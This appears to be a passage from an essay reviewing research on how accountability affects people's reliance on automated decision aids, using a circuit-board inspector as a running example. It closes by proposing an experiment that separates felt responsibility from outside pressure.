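Whether accountability to others improves judgement depends heavily on the details. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of research to find out when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. According to Wilkins's summary, they found the clearest benefits when people learned before deciding that they would be accountable, and did not know the views of the person they would answer to. In an interview in Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that for accountability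 to help, people must also respect this person and not feel pressed to defend what they have already said or done. He thought that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

An experiment with 325 people shows why these conditions matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked them about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. The researchers promised some participants anonymity and had them sign with a five-digit number they chose. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of these knew that the other person was consistently liberal, some knew that the person was consistently conservative, and some knew nothing about the person's views.

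All participants rated the policies and wrote down their thoughts on each, half of them before committing to a rating and half afterwards. The researchers then scored the thoughts for complexity. A participant who only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1, while one who was torn between horror at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3.

The results supported three predictions, each of which has a counterpart in the factory:

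- **People who know what their audience thinks move towards it.** An inspector whose supervisor swears by the robot will be inclined to pass whatever the robot passes.
- **People who don't know, and have not committed themselves, criticise their own thinking in advance.** She looks for the crack that somebody might point out to her on Friday.
- **People who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right.** If the demand for an explanation comes after the board has gone, she will explain why passing it was reasonable.

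These were opinions about politics, though, and a more complex opinion isn't necessarily more accurate. An inspector checking for a cracked capacitor needs to look closely at the board and may have no arguments to weigh. Mosier and colleagues acknowledged in their 1996 paper that nobody had yet established how far the benefits of accountability carry over from judgements to performance.

It is also hard to keep an audience's views unknown. Wilkins points out that most people at work answer to somebody familiar, such as a manager. After a few Fridays, the inspector will know what her supervisor thinks of the robot and which questions he likes to ask, and any benefit from not knowing may disappear.

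Accountability to others can lead people to conform because it feels safer. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) studied a simulated meeting about advertising copy among professionals from several agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could make them favour information that was acceptable to the people they answered to. Hall (2015) cites studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed evaluations of employees. An inspector who expects to answer to a supporter of the robot might therefore follow it to protect herself, even when she has doubts.

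### Answering for the method or the result

A supervisor can ask how the inspector decided or only whether she was right. *Process accountability* means expecting to justify how one reached a decision, and *outcome accountability* means expecting to answer for how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how managers should evaluate employees, reviews psychological experiments that favour process accountability but also argues that this research has blind spots.

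When an aid is good, a supervisor is more likely to catch an inspector who has stopped checking by asking about her process than by auditing her results. Suppose her 95 per cent aid lets through about one faulty board in 400, and each week her supervisor has an expert examine ten boards. The chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − (399 ÷ 400)¹⁰, or about 2.5 per cent, so an inspector who looks at nothing will have a clean record in about 39 weeks out of 40. If the supervisor instead asks what she saw beside the third capacitor, he may find out in the first week that she isn't checking.

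But questions about the process can reward people for checking without paying attention. If the supervisor asks only whether she looked at every part of the board, she can truthfully say yes even if she didn't take in what was there. The Berlin students who worked after the robot may also have looked without taking in what they saw.

### A poor aid in a combat task

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, varied both accountability and the aid's reliability. Fifty-two undergraduates searched for targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students who were not accountable made more errors with the less reliable aid, but accountability removed this difference.

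The accountable students probably searched harder themselves when the aid was poor. They could have done this without feeling any more or less responsible. Guessing between two equally likely answers is right half the time, so an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time is hardly worth following, and anyone with a reason to be accurate should soon learn to ignore it.

Accountability made its difference with the weaker aid, which is a little hard to explain by diffusion. People have more reason to leave work to a capable aid than to a poor one, so if accountability worked by restoring responsibility they had shifted to the aid, we might expect it to help most with the better one. But the weaker aid also left more errors to prevent, and this alone could explain the result.

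Another possible cause is obedience. According to Wilkins, the experimenters in earlier accountability studies posed as authority figures and stayed nearby. Participants may have worked harder because someone in charge was present, without thinking much about how they would explain themselves.

### Sharing nurses with a computer

In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) had 40 people each manage a simulated hospital for 16 minutes while an AI agent managed another. Wilkins's thesis describes what appears to be the same experiment. Some patients needed a doctor and a nurse, and others needed a surgeon and a nurse. Participants could lend staff to the agent, which lent staff to them about as generously as they did to it.

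One group read beforehand that they would have to justify their strategies to an expert in an interview at the end. The researcher told the other group that a hard-drive fault prevented the computer from collecting data, and left an unplugged drive beside it to make this believable. The researcher also posed as an assistant who knew little about the study, to avoid seeming like an authority figure.

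| Average result | Expected an interview | Thought nothing was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the computer | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients treated by the participant | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated by the computer | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in all | 137.55 | 135.8 |

Accountable participants lent about 50 per cent more staff than participants who were not accountable. They treated fewer patients themselves and the computer treated more, and all these differences were significant. The total number of patients treated did not differ significantly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from about two patients fewer to five more, so accountability may have improved the joint result slightly or not at all.

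Wilkins reads the extra lending as greater engagement with the system as a whole. But accountable participants did not report more effort (3.10 on a scale from 0 to 7, against 3.40 in the other group). They may have lent more because they guessed that an interviewer would approve of generosity, much as Tetlock and colleagues found that people gave acceptable answers to an audience whose views they knew.

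The control group makes the result harder to interpret. Those participants believed that no data would survive, so they expected no interview and also had less reason to treat the task as serious research. They may have treated it as a game and tried to maximize their own score. The computer also gave no advice, so no participant had anything to check. The experiment shows that accountability can change how people treat a machine partner, but it does not show that accountability reduces overreliance.

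Wilkins also tried to measure accountability by asking participants how prepared they felt to justify their decisions to an interviewer. The accountable group averaged slightly lower, 5.55 out of 7 against 5.95, though the difference was not significant. The question probably measured confidence, since someone who expects a real interview may feel less ready for it than someone who knows it will never happen.

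### Accuracy as a defence

Accountability could even make people rely more on an aid if its record is easy to cite. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people give more weight to more accurate human advisers, but say it is unclear whether knowing an algorithm's accuracy rate has the same effect.

Operating decisions concern how a firm runs its business, while reporting decisions concern what it tells investors and other outsiders. A manager who has to defend a reported figure to an auditor might find it useful to say that the algorithm behind it is right 95 per cent of the time. That would give her a reason to keep the algorithm's figure, one she would not have if the decision stayed inside the firm. She could be relying on the algorithm *because* she expects to answer for the result, while feeling just as responsible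 for it. But an auditor who asked how she had verified this particular figure would give her a reason to check it.

### A two-by-two test

Researchers could separate felt responsibility from accountability by varying both in the same experiment. In the circuit-board test that compares sole with shared responsibility, they could tell a random selection of people in each group that they may have to justify their decisions, and keep the rest anonymous.

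The demand for justification should meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Participants would hear about it before the first board and would not know the interviewer's opinion of the robot. The interviewer would ask how they made their decisions rather than whether they were right.

The most useful boards would be ones the interviewer never sees. All participants would inspect two kinds of board in alternating batches. In the accountable groups, the interviewer could ask about any of the *open* boards but would never learn how a participant had handled the *private* ones. In the anonymous groups, nobody would ask about either kind. The software would store records under numbers that participants chose themselves, as in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment. To avoid the problem with the hospital game, the researchers would make clear that private boards matter as much as open ones, for example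 by taking the same amount from a charity for each missed fault on either kind.

The explanations then predict different patterns of checking:

| Explanation | Private boards, sole against shared responsibility | Private boards, accountable against anonymous | Open boards, accountable against anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only felt responsibility matters, and the interview doesn't change it | More checking with sole responsibility | No difference | No difference |
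| Only outside pressure matters | No difference | No difference | More checking when accountable |
| Both matter, separately | More checking with sole responsibility | No difference | More checking when accountable |
| The interview also makes people feel more responsible | More checking with sole responsibility | More checking when accountable | More checking when accountable |
| People ease off only because the robot is good | No difference | No difference | No difference |

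A difference between sole and shared responsibility on the private boards would be the best evidence for diffusion, because fear of the interview could not explain it when participants have nothing to fear. As in the simpler test, ratings of felt responsibility would also have to differ, and estimates of the robot's accuracy would have to stay the same.

If the accountable groups checked private boards more, the result would be harder to interpret. An inspector who works carefully on the open boards may keep the same routine on the private ones out of habit, without feeling more responsible for them. Her rating of felt responsibility would help tell habit from felt responsibility, and so would a separate group that inspected only private boards after hearing about an interview on an unrelated task.

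The open boards could also hide diffusion. Suppose anonymous participants check 70 per cent of boards when they have sole responsibility and 50 per cent when they share it, while accountable participants check 75 and 73 per cent of the open boards. Accountability shrinks the gap from 20 points to 2 by giving almost everyone enough reason to check. An experiment in which all participants expected to be questioned could therefore find no effect of shared responsibility, even though the effect would be large if nobody were watching.

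Cymek's experiments with two people monitoring one machine covered part of this design. Expecting individual feedback largely prevented loafing among people with a partner. But they shared the job with another person rather than an automated system, and the experiments included no private checks to test whether the improvement would have outlasted the feedback.

The full design would be expensive because it needs thousands of participants. Detecting the modest effect of 0.15 standard deviations assumed earlier takes about 700 people with sole responsibility and 700 with shared responsibility. On the private boards, four groups of 350 would be enough if accountability made no difference there, because the researchers could then combine the accountable and anonymous groups. On the open boards, testing whether accountability completely removes the same effect would take about 1,400 people in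 each of the four groups, or 5,600 in all, because the test compares two differences and each adds its own random error.
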